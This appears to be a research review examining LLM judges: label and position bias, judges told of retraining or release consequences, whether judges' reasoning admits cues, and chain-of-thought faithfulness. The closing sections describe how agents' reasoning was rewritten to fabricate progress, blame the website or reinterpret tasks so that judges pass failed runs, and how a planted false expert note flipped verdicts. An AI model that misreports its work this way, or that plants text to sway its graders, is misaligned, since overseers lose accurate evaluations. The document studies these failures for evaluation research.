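In the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the first story varied more between pairs of labels than it did when the labels in a pair were swapped. When the labels were "human" and "unknown source", it picked the first story 85% of the time with the labels one way round and 79% the other way. When they were "language model" and "unknown source", it picked the first story 58% and 53% of the time. Swapping the labels shifted the rate by only 6 and 5 points, but the average rate differed by about 26 points between the two pairs. The shift doesn't capture this difference because swapping labels can't detect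 an influence that stays the same whichever way round they are. Some labels may make the judge rely less on position, or the runs may have differed for a reason unrelated to the labels. Repeated runs would help to separate these explanations.

Most of GPT-4o's figures are identical in the two papers, so the second probably carried them over. They shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### A reason written after the verdict

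In both papers, the judge had to give its choice first and then a brief reason. The reason was therefore written after the verdict, although Marioriyad and colleagues sometimes call it a chain of thought.

The experiments show that reading rationales is an unreliable way to detect a label's influence, but they don't show whether a judge that reasons before deciding would leave the label out of that reasoning. Such a judge might write "the second answer is from 1950, so it may be outdated" and decide accordingly, and an auditor would then see the bias.

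The wording of the prompt also matters. The researchers asked the judges why the chosen response was better, and most people would answer that by citing its clarity or accuracy, even if something else had decided their choice. The researchers didn't ask whether the label had influenced the judges. The instructions didn't prevent judges from mentioning labels, though, since Qwen and Gemma often did so under the same instructions.

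Benchmarks that publish a verdict with a short justification often present the verdict first, and the result applies directly to them. Judges that grade agents more often write their reasoning first, as the judge of the Beppu booking did.

### Labels on summaries of equal quality

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to remove quality differences. They had one language model write two summaries of each document, then presented summary 1 as the work of a language model and summary 2 as that of an older program that extracts sentences. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92. Any strong preference for either summary should therefore come from something other than quality.

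Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compared 1,000 pairs. They saw the summaries without labels, with the original labels, with the labels exchanged, and with a "placebo" badge that looked credible but carried no information. The table gives the number of times each judge preferred summary 1 when the prompt asked directly for a verdict:

| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Labels exchanged | Placebo badge |
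|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

A judge that follows the labels should switch to summary 2 when the labels are swapped, but none of the five did. By the label-swap measure, the shift is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the jump from the first column to the second as a very large bias in favour of summaries labelled as the work of a language model.

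One possible explanation is that any label pushes these judges towards summary 1, whatever it says. Another is that the counts record which label won, not which summary, in which case Mistral and Zephyr followed the label every time. The paper's main text supports the first explanation, reporting almost no movement towards the exchanged labels under the direct prompt, but its appendix supports the second, describing the same counts as strong anchoring to incorrect labels. Without the individual verdicts, it isn't possible to tell whether the label's content mattered.

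The placebo results suggest that the information in the badge may not have mattered much. A badge with no information raised Mistral's figure from 550 to 1,000 and Gemma's from 540 to 960, but lowered Qwen2.5's to 230.

The study also tested whether judges revise their verdicts when they are shown the original labels after deciding with the exchanged ones. Under the direct prompt, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Mistral changed 76%, although its totals were identical whether it saw only the exchanged labels or only the original ones. The paper doesn't report a comparison in which judges were only asked to reconsider, which would have been useful because models often back down when someone corrects them or asks them again.

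Tapwal and colleagues assessed the explanations by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, rather than by counting acknowledgements. One score covers the cases where the labels did not change the verdict. It is the share of explanations in those cases that were closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other one. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, and Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr scored between 0 and 0.10. An explanation unrelated to either label would be closer to one or the other more or less by chance, so a score of about 0.5 would be unremarkable. The researchers nevertheless take Mistral's 0.43 as a sign of alignment with the label.

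A further score measures how much the wording of an explanation changes when labels appear and the verdict doesn't. It is defined as

*δ* = (1 − cos(*x*, *y*)) / 2,

where *x* and *y* are the embeddings of the two explanations and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Identical explanations score 0. Unrelated texts usually have a cosine near zero, so they score about 0.5. The reported values are 0.75 to 0.81, which would mean that the two explanations were close to opposites in meaning, although they defended the same verdict on the same summaries. The paper also defines the share of explanations whose change exceeds a threshold, and the figures may be that share. In either case they measure rewriting, and an explanation can change a lot without hiding anything. These explanations, too, came after the verdict.

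The researchers also altered the summaries themselves, padding one with redundant text or making its tone more confident. Under the direct prompt, between 4% and 11% of verdicts moved towards the altered summary. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations echoed the padding, for example by praising detail, and between 48% and 67% echoed the confident tone. When an explanation praises padding as detail, an auditor can see what swayed the judge and could catch the mistake by reading the summary. That isn't possible when the explanation never refers to the cue.

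In a final check, the two summaries were identical and only their labels differed. The judges declared a tie in between 976 and 987 of 1,000 cases. This fits the idea that labels determine the outcome mainly when a judge can see a difference in wording but has little reason to prefer either version. However, this check probably used a different prompt, because the direct prompt produced no ties in the conditions in the table.

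### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

Unlike the label studies, *Context Over Content* includes a judge that reasons before it decides. It also uses a different kind of cue. The researchers told the judge what would happen to the model whose output it was grading, and checked whether the judge became more lenient.

The study used a fixed set of 1,520 responses prepared in advance. Some were safe and helpful, some were refusals, some were openly harmful, and some were borderline, such as one that accurately explained which household chemicals react dangerously but gave no warning. Three judges marked each response as safe or unsafe under four versions of the system prompt, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One version was neutral, and each of the others added a consequence of the scores: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn,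 or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

The largest shift the paper highlights came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on borderline responses from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It marked 33.1% of them as unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when high scores would lead to release, a difference of about 15 responses in 150.

This result doesn't hold up well on a second safety dataset, WildGuard. On borderline responses to WildGuard prompts, the same judge with the same framing became slightly stricter, going from 34.9% to 37.2%. It also became stricter on the other three kinds of WildGuard response. Averaged over both datasets and all four kinds of response, the release framing made the judge only about 0.3 points more lenient.

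The averages for the other judges are also smaller than the paper's summary reports. The summary gives shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across the nine combinations of judge and framing. Averaging the paper's detailed results gives shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points, all still towards leniency.

The paper reports only one run of the neutral prompt, so it is unclear how much the verdicts would have varied without any framing. This matters most for the R1 judge, which the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They report that its drop from 33.1% to 26.0% under the retraining framing was significant at the 1% level, using a test that compares how many verdicts moved each way. With a net change of about ten responses, the test could reach that level only if no more than about 15 of the 150 verdicts changed. That would be remarkably few for a model that samples its words at random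 and is grading material chosen to be ambiguous.

The paper's main statistical argument is a count. It divides the results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, dataset, kind of response and framing, and reports that 58 show leniency, which would be very unlikely by chance. The count has several problems:

- It includes cells with no change. The detailed results contain 46 cells that moved towards leniency, 10 that stayed the same and 16 that moved towards strictness, which makes 56 and not 58 even with the zeros included.
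- Some of the zeros could hardly have been anything else. The Qwen judge marked no refusals as unsafe under the neutral prompt, so it had no room to become more lenient.
- The cells aren't independent. All three framings use the same responses and the same neutral run, so an unusually strict neutral run would make all three look lenient. On HarmBench refusals, DeepSeek-V3 marked a single response as unsafe under the neutral prompt and none under the framings. This one response accounts for three of the lenient cells.

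Averaging the three framings for each judge, dataset and kind of response leaves 24 comparisons. Of these, 17 move towards leniency, 5 move towards strictness and 2 stay the same. If each were an independent coin toss, a result at least this lopsided would occur a little under 1% of the time. A small shift towards leniency is therefore likely, but the evidence is weaker than that percentage would suggest because the comparisons for one judge may still vary together.

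It isn't clear that the stakes caused the shift. Each of the three framings mentioned both a consequence and that the evaluation concerned safety, while the neutral prompt gave no context. A judge might change its threshold simply because it has more information about the setting. A prompt with a similar amount of safety context but no consequences would have tested this. The release framing should have made a careful judge stricter, since a lenient mistake would reach millions of people, but the overall shift went the same way as for retraining and withdrawal. The researchers suggest that training has given these models a general tendency to avoid conflict.

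The count of 72 excludes the third set of prompts, which came from MT-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary questions. DeepSeek-V3 marked 55% of refusals to these questions as unsafe under the neutral prompt, and between 59% and 66% under the three framings. It became 6 to 13 points more lenient on the flawed answers. General leniency would not explain why it judged refusals more strictly.

### A search that found no mentions

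Of the three judges, only R1 wrote a chain of thought before its verdict. *Context Over Content* searched these chains for signs that the judge had noticed the framing and reports finding none in 4,560 judgments. If that is right, it is stronger evidence than the lack of any mention of the labels in the label studies' rationales, because the chains could have influenced the verdicts.

The number of judgments is uncertain. The results tables account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments, although the paper reports that it excluded none. Most of the missing judgments are from MT-Bench, where some cells contain about ten of the 80 responses.

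The search itself is a bigger concern. It used five groups of phrases, covering retraining, withdrawal, release, consequences in general and strategic caution. Keyword searches can miss paraphrases, and Young's comparison of detectors showed that the choice of detector can change an acknowledgement rate by tens of percentage points. But this list also includes the ordinary words "consequence" and "production". The judge was assessing thousands of responses about matters such as dangerous chemicals and other harmful requests, so its reasoning could easily have included a phrase like "legal consequences" or "the production of a toxic gas", either of which would have counted as a match.

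The search would normally have turned up a few false positives, so exactly zero matches is suspicious. It may have used narrower patterns than the paper lists, or it may not have been run on the reasoning at all. The paper doesn't describe testing the search on a few chains of thought known to mention the framing, which would have shown whether it worked.

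## Whether grading makes reasoning less faithful than solving

Many reasoning models mention most of the hints they follow when they answer questions, while judges in the label studies rarely mentioned the labels that shifted their verdicts. One might conclude that a model is less open about its reasons when it grades than when it solves. Stated precisely, the claim is that for the same model and the same cue,

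*P*(acknowledges the cue | the cue changed its verdict) < *P*(acknowledges the cue | the cue changed its answer).

No study seems to have measured the faithfulness of reasoning in both grading and solving. The claim that grading makes reasoning less faithful rests on separate studies of solvers and judges, which also differ in their models, cues and the kind of text they examined.

### Comparing the published rates

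The models in Young's runs acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, and the hint was acknowledged in about 88% of the chains of thought and about 33% of the visible answers.

The table sets these figures beside the other rates for solvers and judges.

| Role | Study | Text examined | Cue | Cases counted | Acknowledgement rate |
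|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Chen and colleagues, two models | Reasoning before the answer | Right or wrong hint | Answers that moved to the hint | 25% and 39% |
| Solver | Young, twelve models | Reasoning before the answer | Wrong hint | Answers that moved to the hint | 70% or 83%, depending on the detector |
| Solver | *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, twelve models | Reasoning before the answer | Misleading hint | Influenced answers | 88% |
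| Solver | The same | Visible answer | Misleading hint | Influenced answers | 33% |
| Judge | Marioriyad and colleagues, six models, factual questions | Rationale after the verdict | Date | All verdicts | 0–57% |
| Judge | The same, stories | Rationale after the verdict | Date | All verdicts | 0–5% |
| Judge | The same, stories | Rationale after the verdict | Author's education | All verdicts | 1.5–13% |
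| Judge | *Context Over Content*, one model | Reasoning before the verdict | Consequences of the scores | All verdicts | 0% |

A rationale written after a verdict resembles a solver's visible answer more than the solver's chain of thought. The solvers' own rate is 55 points lower in their visible answers than in their chains of thought, even though none of them was grading. Only one judge in the table reasoned before its verdict, and its reported zero is suspicious.

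The models also differ. The six judges in the label study are older or simpler models that don't write a separate chain of thought before they respond. The solvers are reasoning models, which tend to do better on hint tests in any case.

The cues also differ in kind, since a hint names an answer while a date only makes one answer look more or less attractive. Whether the task is open-ended may matter too. Marioriyad and colleagues found that, on average, judges shifted more on stories than on factual questions (about 23 points against 18) and mentioned the labels less often. They suggest that judges with vague criteria rely more on shortcuts that they don't report. Hint tests normally use questions with one right answer, so comparing solvers with judges of short stories partly compares closed questions with open ones.

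Detectors make different mistakes in different data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures how often models acknowledge biases in their reasoning, checked two detectors against 50 hand-labelled texts. A language model agreed with the labels on 49 texts and a keyword search on 45. In all five of its errors, the keyword search flagged a mention where there was none. Young's search patterns, by contrast, missed many mentions that a panel of models found.

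The judges' rates cover all verdicts, while the solvers' rates cover only changed answers. For the stories, it is possible to calculate how much this could affect the comparison. Each of the 100 pairs produced two explanations, one for each arrangement of the labels. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 10 of the 200 explanations (5%). Its shift of 29 points means that at least 29 pairs, with 58 explanations, changed verdict. Even if all 10 mentions came from those pairs, Qwen acknowledged the date in at most 10 of 58 explanations, or 17%. Dividing the mention rate by the shift in this way gives a ceiling of 19% or less for all six judges and both labels. It gives no useful limit for Qwen on the factual questions, where its mention rate (57%) was higher than its shift (32 points).

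The fairest available comparison is therefore between judges' rationales about stories, at most 19%, and solvers' visible answers, at 33%. This gap is much smaller than the one between 5% and 88%, and differences in models, cues and detectors could easily explain it.

### How much reasoning a verdict needs

There is still reason to expect reasoning to be less faithful in grading than in solving. METR argued that a model can leave information out of its reasoning if it can use that information without working anything out. If judges can reach many verdicts without written reasoning, the reasoning they do write may often have little to do with the verdict.

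Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested what happens when judges don't write any reasons. Thirteen judges compared answers to 650 questions. Each question had six candidate answers, which makes 15 pairs, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they were close in quality. The researchers measured the share of pairs for which the two orders gave conflicting results. Their main experiment asked for an explanation before the verdict, and a follow-up asked for the verdict alone. These are seven of the thirteen results on the hard version:

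| Judge | Conflicting pairs with an explanation | Conflicting pairs with the verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to explain their judgments, while some of the strongest remain stable or improve without doing so. There are clear exceptions. GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent of the thirteen judges when it explained its judgments, and became more consistent when it didn't. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed, although the 30-billion version became much less consistent. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, and so were easier to compare, ten of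 the thirteen judges became less consistent without an explanation.

The explanation could have had an effect even if the average stayed stable. A judge could contradict itself equally often in both experiments and still give different verdicts on many individual pairs. It could also improve its score by declaring more ties, since a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. Asking for only the verdict may not stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from reasoning, because it normally reasons before it writes its visible output. DeepSeek-V3 has no such phase, so it is better evidence that a capable judge can manage without written reasons.

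How much a model needs its reasoning may depend more on the task's difficulty than on whether it is solving or grading. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* altered one step in correct chains of thought, deleted everything after it and had the model continue, then measured how often the continuation followed the altered step to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 3.9% on school maths problems (where its normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on general-knowledge questions (74.8%) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks (57.9%).

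The alterations to the maths problems changed numbers while the others changed words, so the researchers also swapped the two types. Changing words in school maths led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of continuations, and changing numbers in the hard set's arithmetic did so in 64.5%, which suggests that difficulty matters more than the type of alteration. Ordinary error may explain part of the increase, since a model is more likely to make mistakes on a hard task even without an alteration. An automatic rule had classed one group of cases from the hard set as following the altered step, but two human annotators decided that 40% of them had ignored it.

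None of these tasks involved grading, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the pattern carries over to grading, a judge's reasoning will affect its verdict little when the verdict is easy and a lot when it is hard. Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, which would support the claim that grading makes reasoning less faithful. But a judge that has to find one wrong date in a 21-step booking may need its reasoning more than a solver answering a four-option question does.

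A verdict is often a choice between two values, and models can settle such choices before they start to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a model's final yes or no from its internal activations just before the reasoning began. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the task most like grading, models judged whether a social interaction was acceptable. The classifier scored at least 0.993 on this task for all five small models, and writing out reasoning slightly lowered the accuracy of four of them. On logical deduction, where reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, the classifier scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

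The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction the classifier had found. This often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes made up a fact to support the new answer, in one case writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The same intervention rarely changed answers in the one reasoning model they tried, so the result may not apply to judges that reason at length. Also, a model that decides early can still truthfully report why it decided.

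Shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily mean fewer acknowledgements either. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reason more briefly. The models acknowledged biasing cues about as often as before, except when training had shortened their reasoning very heavily. The researchers point out that admitting a user's suggestion influenced an answer may take only one sentence.

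Some judges' written reasoning reveals a good deal about how they reached a verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases before deciding. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge got right without it. Another model compared the runs with and without the note. It classified 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals as cases in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated but still failed the run. These percentages aren't acknowledgement rates, but an auditor reading such a record could see that the evidence hadn't decided the verdict.

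### Cues that arrive with the material

In a typical hint test, the user's message contains the hint. A judge may instead find a cue in a document, a log or tool output. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues studied whether a cue's location affects what models disclose. Their test, FACE-Eval, doesn't involve grading. It has 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

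In each prompt, a user wants help with a contested question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue reveals the user's leanings, either in a short summary or in raw material such as emails, Slack messages or browsing history. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result that the researchers wrote in advance.

The measure is the share of preference-following answers for which the model states in its chain of thought that it has decided to tailor the answer. A model that mentions the cue, such as the user's conservative views, and then argues the conservative side doesn't meet this standard unless it says it is adapting to those views. The researchers counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue.

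All 15 open-weight models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. But OLMo seldom followed preferences that came from a tool, so it had few chances to do so silently. A second measure takes this into account:

silent adoption = *F* × (1 − *V*),

where *F* is the share of all cued cases in which the answer follows the preference, and *V* is the share of those in which the reasoning states the decision. If a model follows the preference in 50% of cases and says so in 60% of those, its silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Silent adoption was higher for tool results in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 points. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and a trajectory is mostly raw material.

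Gema and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from how models learned to treat tool results in training, from different habits of reporting, or from a detector that responds to differences in phrasing. A second detector model found the same main patterns but gave higher rates for every model. The models also responded to a single tool call they hadn't chosen to make, which is far simpler than a real agent run. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in silent adoption for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, most of the narrowing came from the models silently adopting preferences in the user's message more often.

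If the result holds for judges, they may acknowledge fewer cues in practice because of where the cues appear. A solver that found the same hint in a tool's output would presumably acknowledge it less often too, so this wouldn't be an effect of grading itself. It also can't explain the low rates in the label studies, which put the labels directly in the prompt. Cues inside a trajectory may also have less influence. Brown and colleagues found that their false note changed verdicts about half as much when they inserted it partway through the trajectory as when they put it in the system prompt or a final user message.

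Judges' instructions could have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues instruct their judge to be objective and to ignore the length and order of the answers. When Luo and colleagues told solvers to ignore the user's opinion, the solvers almost stopped acknowledging the hints they still followed. A judge told to ignore length and order may likewise not mention them when they influence its decision.

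### An experiment to decide the question

A direct test could use questions with one right answer and give the same model two versions of each. In the solving version, the model chooses between a right option and a wrong one. In the grading version, it reads that two students submitted those options and decides which student is correct. Both versions include the same sentence attributing the wrong option to a professor. The two tasks are about equally hard, and the main difference is whether the model is solving or grading.

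The solving and grading versions would each run with either the reasoning or the decision first, and with the professor's opinion in either the user's message or a tool result, making eight conditions. If grading itself reduces acknowledgement of the opinion, judges should acknowledge it less often than solvers whenever the order and placement are the same for both. If the gap appears only between judges that decide first and solvers that reason first, the order explains it. A later stage could use whole trajectories, on tasks where the model is equally accurate as a solver and as a judge when there is no cue.

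Every question would also need two runs without a cue, to show how often the model changes its answer by chance. The usual correction for hint tests won't work here because it needs a third option to detect random switching, and these questions have only two. A placebo sentence, like the uninformative badge that Tapwal and colleagues used, would show whether any added text has the same effect as the cue.

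*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) provides useful labels for this measurement. Its detector classes a hint as not mentioned, mentioned, or influential, where "influential" means that at least one step of the reasoning uses the hint as a reason. The main result would be the share of cue-driven decisions labelled influential, corrected for chance. People should label a few hundred texts from each role to check the detector. The researchers should also run it on the texts without a cue, because general caution in a model's wording can look like an acknowledgement. Since the cue may sway the model on different questions in the two roles, they should also report silent adoption over all cases and compare the roles on the questions where the cue swayed the model in both.

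The number of cue-driven decisions needed in each role is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*s*(1 − *s*) + *g*(1 − *g*)] / (*s* − *g*)²,

where *s* and *g* are the true acknowledgement rates when solving and grading. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 70% and 55%, *n* is about 160. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that, averaged over twelve bias tests, the median 2026 language-model judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. If the professor's opinion has a similar effect, each condition needs about 1,650 questions, or 13,200 cued decisions for all eight. A gap of only 10 points, between 70% and 60%, would take about 3,600 questions per condition.

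Testing one model wouldn't settle the question for others, so the experiment should include several open-weight families whose full reasoning the researchers can read. Feng and colleagues estimate that 19,500 judgments by an inexpensive model cost less than $7. Long chains of thought would cost more, but a small research group should still be able to afford the whole experiment.

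## How an agent's account of its work changes the verdict

A date label or a note about retraining gives a judge no information about how well an agent did its work. The agent's chain of thought is harder to disregard because it is part of the evidence. *Gaming the Judge* measures how much rewriting the chain of thought can change a verdict when the rest of the run stays the same.

### Two agents with nearly equal success

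Khalifa and colleagues first ran two agents, both using GPT-5-mini to operate a browser, on 50 booking, shopping and navigation tasks. They instructed one agent to describe plainly what happened, including pages that didn't load and buttons it couldn't find, and the other to sound confident and play down any problems. The two completed nearly the same share of the tasks, but GLM-4.1V scored the confident agent 19.6 percentage points above its true success rate, and GPT-4o scored it 22.9 points above.

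Both judges scored the confident agent substantially higher than the plainly worded one. This comparison matters more than an overcount alone, which wouldn't prove much because GPT-4o overrates any agent that fails often. If an agent succeeded at one task in five, GPT-4o's usual error rates would add about 22 points to its score.

The demonstration is small, since 20 points on 50 tasks is about ten runs. Neither figure is a multiple of 2 points, as a single count over 50 tasks would be, so some runs probably dropped out or the figures are averages. The instruction to sound confident may also have changed what the agent did, for example by making it stop earlier or present its final answer differently. Equal success rates don't rule this out, because some failed runs look much more like successes than others.

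### Rewriting only the reasoning

The main experiment avoids this problem by using completed runs. It uses 800 trajectories from 659 web tasks. Khalifa and colleagues took 300 from AgentRewardBench and collected the other 500 with agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-405B. The published error rates imply that about 360 of the runs were failures and 440 were successes.

Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step of the failed runs. It had access to the task, the actions and the screenshots, but at each step it could use only what had happened up to that point. Nine judges graded the runs with the original reasoning and again with the rewritten reasoning. Each rewritten thought had to end by naming the real action, so even a thought that falsely claimed success correctly stated what the agent did next.

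Two of the five kinds of rewriting change only the style. "Competence boosting" makes the agent sound confident and decisive, and "reflective reasoning" makes it sound slow and careful. The other three change the content. "Progress fabrication" reports achievements that never happened, "environment blaming" blames the agent's difficulties on invented faults in the website, and "task reinterpretation" restates the goal so that whatever the agent did seems to meet it.

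Style and content overlap because it is hard to write confidently about an action without implying that the action was right. In one example from the paper, an agent is about to search for men's dress shoes, and the confident version already describes this step as setting the correct search parameters.

The researchers report three measures. The flip rate counts only failures that the judge first marked correctly:

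flip rate = *P*(judge passes the rewritten run | judge failed the original run).

The other two compare the judge's false positive rate before the rewriting (*F*) with its rate afterwards (*F*′):

absolute rise = *F*′ − *F*,

relative rise = (*F*′ − *F*) / *F*.

GPT-4o passed about 29 of every 100 failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56 with invented progress, an absolute rise of 27.3 points and a relative rise of 93.8%. The flip rate was 41.8%.

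According to the paper's abstract, manipulated reasoning can inflate false positive rates "by up to 90%". This is a relative rise, close to GPT-4o's figure, and does not mean that a judge passed 90% of the failures or that any rate rose by 90 percentage points. The paper also includes a larger relative rise of 117% for o4-mini, whose false positive rate went from about 6% to 14%.

GPT-4o had correctly failed about 71 of the 100 runs, so a flip rate of 41.8% means that about 30 verdicts changed to a pass. The total number of passes rose by only 27, so about 2 or 3 of the 29 runs that GPT-4o had wrongly passed must have changed to a fail. Invented progress is unlikely to make a judge stricter, so these reversals are probably noise. Their small number suggests that most of the 30 flips to a pass were a response to the new text.

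A shift of this size could easily reorder a leaderboard. In the invented example from the first section, an agent succeeded on 40 of 100 tasks, and a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate reported a success rate of 54%. If invented progress raised the false positive rate to 56.5%, the same judge would pass 34 of the 60 failures and report 70%. An agent that reported its work accurately would need a true success rate of about 67% to get the same score. (This assumes that the embellishment doesn't affect how the judge treats successful runs.)

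### Invented progress, confident style and the choice of judge

Progress fabrication had the largest average effect across the nine judges on both the flip rate and the false positive rate. Competence boosting typically added 5 to 10 points to the false positive rate, and reflective reasoning had the smallest effect.

The experiment had no condition in which Claude reworded the reasoning without trying to make it more persuasive, so some of the rise could come from replacing an agent's clumsy prose with a more capable model's tidier prose. Reflective reasoning is the closest thing to a control, because it also replaces the original text and adds no facts. Its small effect suggests that better prose explains only a small part of progress fabrication's effect.

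The judges differed a great deal. These figures are for progress fabrication:

| Judge | Failures passed, original reasoning | Absolute rise (points) | Failures passed, invented progress | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 | 14% | 117% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 | 23% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27.3 | 56% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 | 78% | 86% |

(The paper names Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.1V as the judges with the highest false positive rates after this rewriting, at over 50%, but its own figures for Pixtral imply about 78%.)

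o4-mini wrongly passed fewer runs than any of the other three judges, but the relative rise makes it look the most easily misled because its starting rate was so low that a few extra errors more than doubled it. The absolute rise can make such a judge look harder to mislead than it is, since a judge that rarely passes failures may be far from its threshold on most of them.

Odds are a fairer basis for comparing judges with different starting rates. The odds of a pass are the number of failures a judge passed divided by the number it rejected. GPT-4o's odds rose from 29/71 to 56/44, roughly a threefold increase. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.4 for o4-mini and almost 5 for Pixtral. By this measure too, the less capable judges were more easily swayed, and their higher starting rates don't account for all of the difference.

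A judge's overall performance on unaltered runs is a poor predictor of its robustness. GLM-4.1V has almost the same F1 score as o4-mini, but invented progress raised GLM-4.1V's false positive rate by at least 20 points. The false positive rate on unaltered runs seems to be a better predictor. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had the lowest rates, and Khalifa and colleagues describe both as relatively robust. The researchers attribute this robustness to better visual reasoning, which would help a judge detect when the agent's text contradicts a screenshot.

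If poor vision were the whole explanation, the effect should disappear when the judge doesn't have to interpret images. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5-mini describe each screenshot in words and gave GPT-4o these captions in place of the screenshots:

| What GPT-4o saw | Absolute rise (points) | Relative rise | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 27.3 | 93.8% | 41.8% |
| Captions | 17.5 | 75.8% | 32.7% |

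The effect was smaller with captions but still large, so difficulty with images isn't the only cause. However, a caption may leave out the detail that would have exposed a false claim, such as which date is highlighted in a calendar, so the test doesn't show that judges ignore clear textual evidence.

The caption figures are also noisier than the screenshot figures. They imply that GPT-4o passed 23 of 100 failures before the rewriting and about 41 after it. A flip rate of 32.7% means that about 25 verdicts changed to a pass, so about 8 of the 23 wrong passes must have changed to a fail, compared with only 2 or 3 of 29 with screenshots. The rewriting was designed to produce more passes, yet about a third of the original passes changed to fails, so GPT-4o's verdicts on captions must have been unstable. The flip rate therefore overstates how far the text persuaded GPT-4o, and the net rise of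 17.5 points is the safer figure.

### Four errors in the judges' reasoning

Khalifa and colleagues read examples in which a judge had changed from a correct failure to a pass, and found four recurring errors.

In some cases, the judge trusted the agent's explanation over the evidence, as it did with the dates of the Beppu booking.

In other cases, the judge changed its interpretation of what the task required. One user asked for cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025, with their durations. The agent opened pages about French Polynesia, Croatia and the Great Lakes, then reported that it had found nothing. With the original reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the run as a failure, citing the agent's moves back and forth between irrelevant pages. The rewritten reasoning presented the same clicks as a systematic review of the site. Gemini then described the search as thorough, counted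 the returns to the homepage as a sign of care, and passed the run on the grounds that finding no such cruises was a valid outcome.

Accepting "none available" differs from accepting a false date, because it could be a correct answer if the agent had searched well enough to support it, and whether it had is a matter of judgment. The rewriting gave an argument for reading the task leniently. Some flips of this kind may involve an argument that a careless human grader would also accept.

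A judge could also mistake effort for completion. One task asked for the highest price paid in 2021 for a high-rise apartment in Mission Bay, San Francisco. The agent found a sale for $1.08 billion, recognised that the property was an office complex, and ended by asking whether it should keep looking. It never gave a price for an apartment. Claude Sonnet 4 still passed the run once competence boosting, a change meant to be purely stylistic, had made the agent sound methodical.

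Judges accepted excuses for failed tasks. In one run, the agent failed to identify a hotel and submitted a contact form instead. The rewritten reasoning emphasised login problems and the website's limits, and the judge treated the form as a satisfactory workaround.

The paper doesn't report how often each error occurred, and its categories overlap. For example, it discusses the apartment search as a case of changed requirements in one place and as partial progress rewarded as completion in another. The analysis also relies on the judges' written reasoning, so it doesn't establish that a particular mistake changed a verdict.

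### Reasoning attached to factual answers

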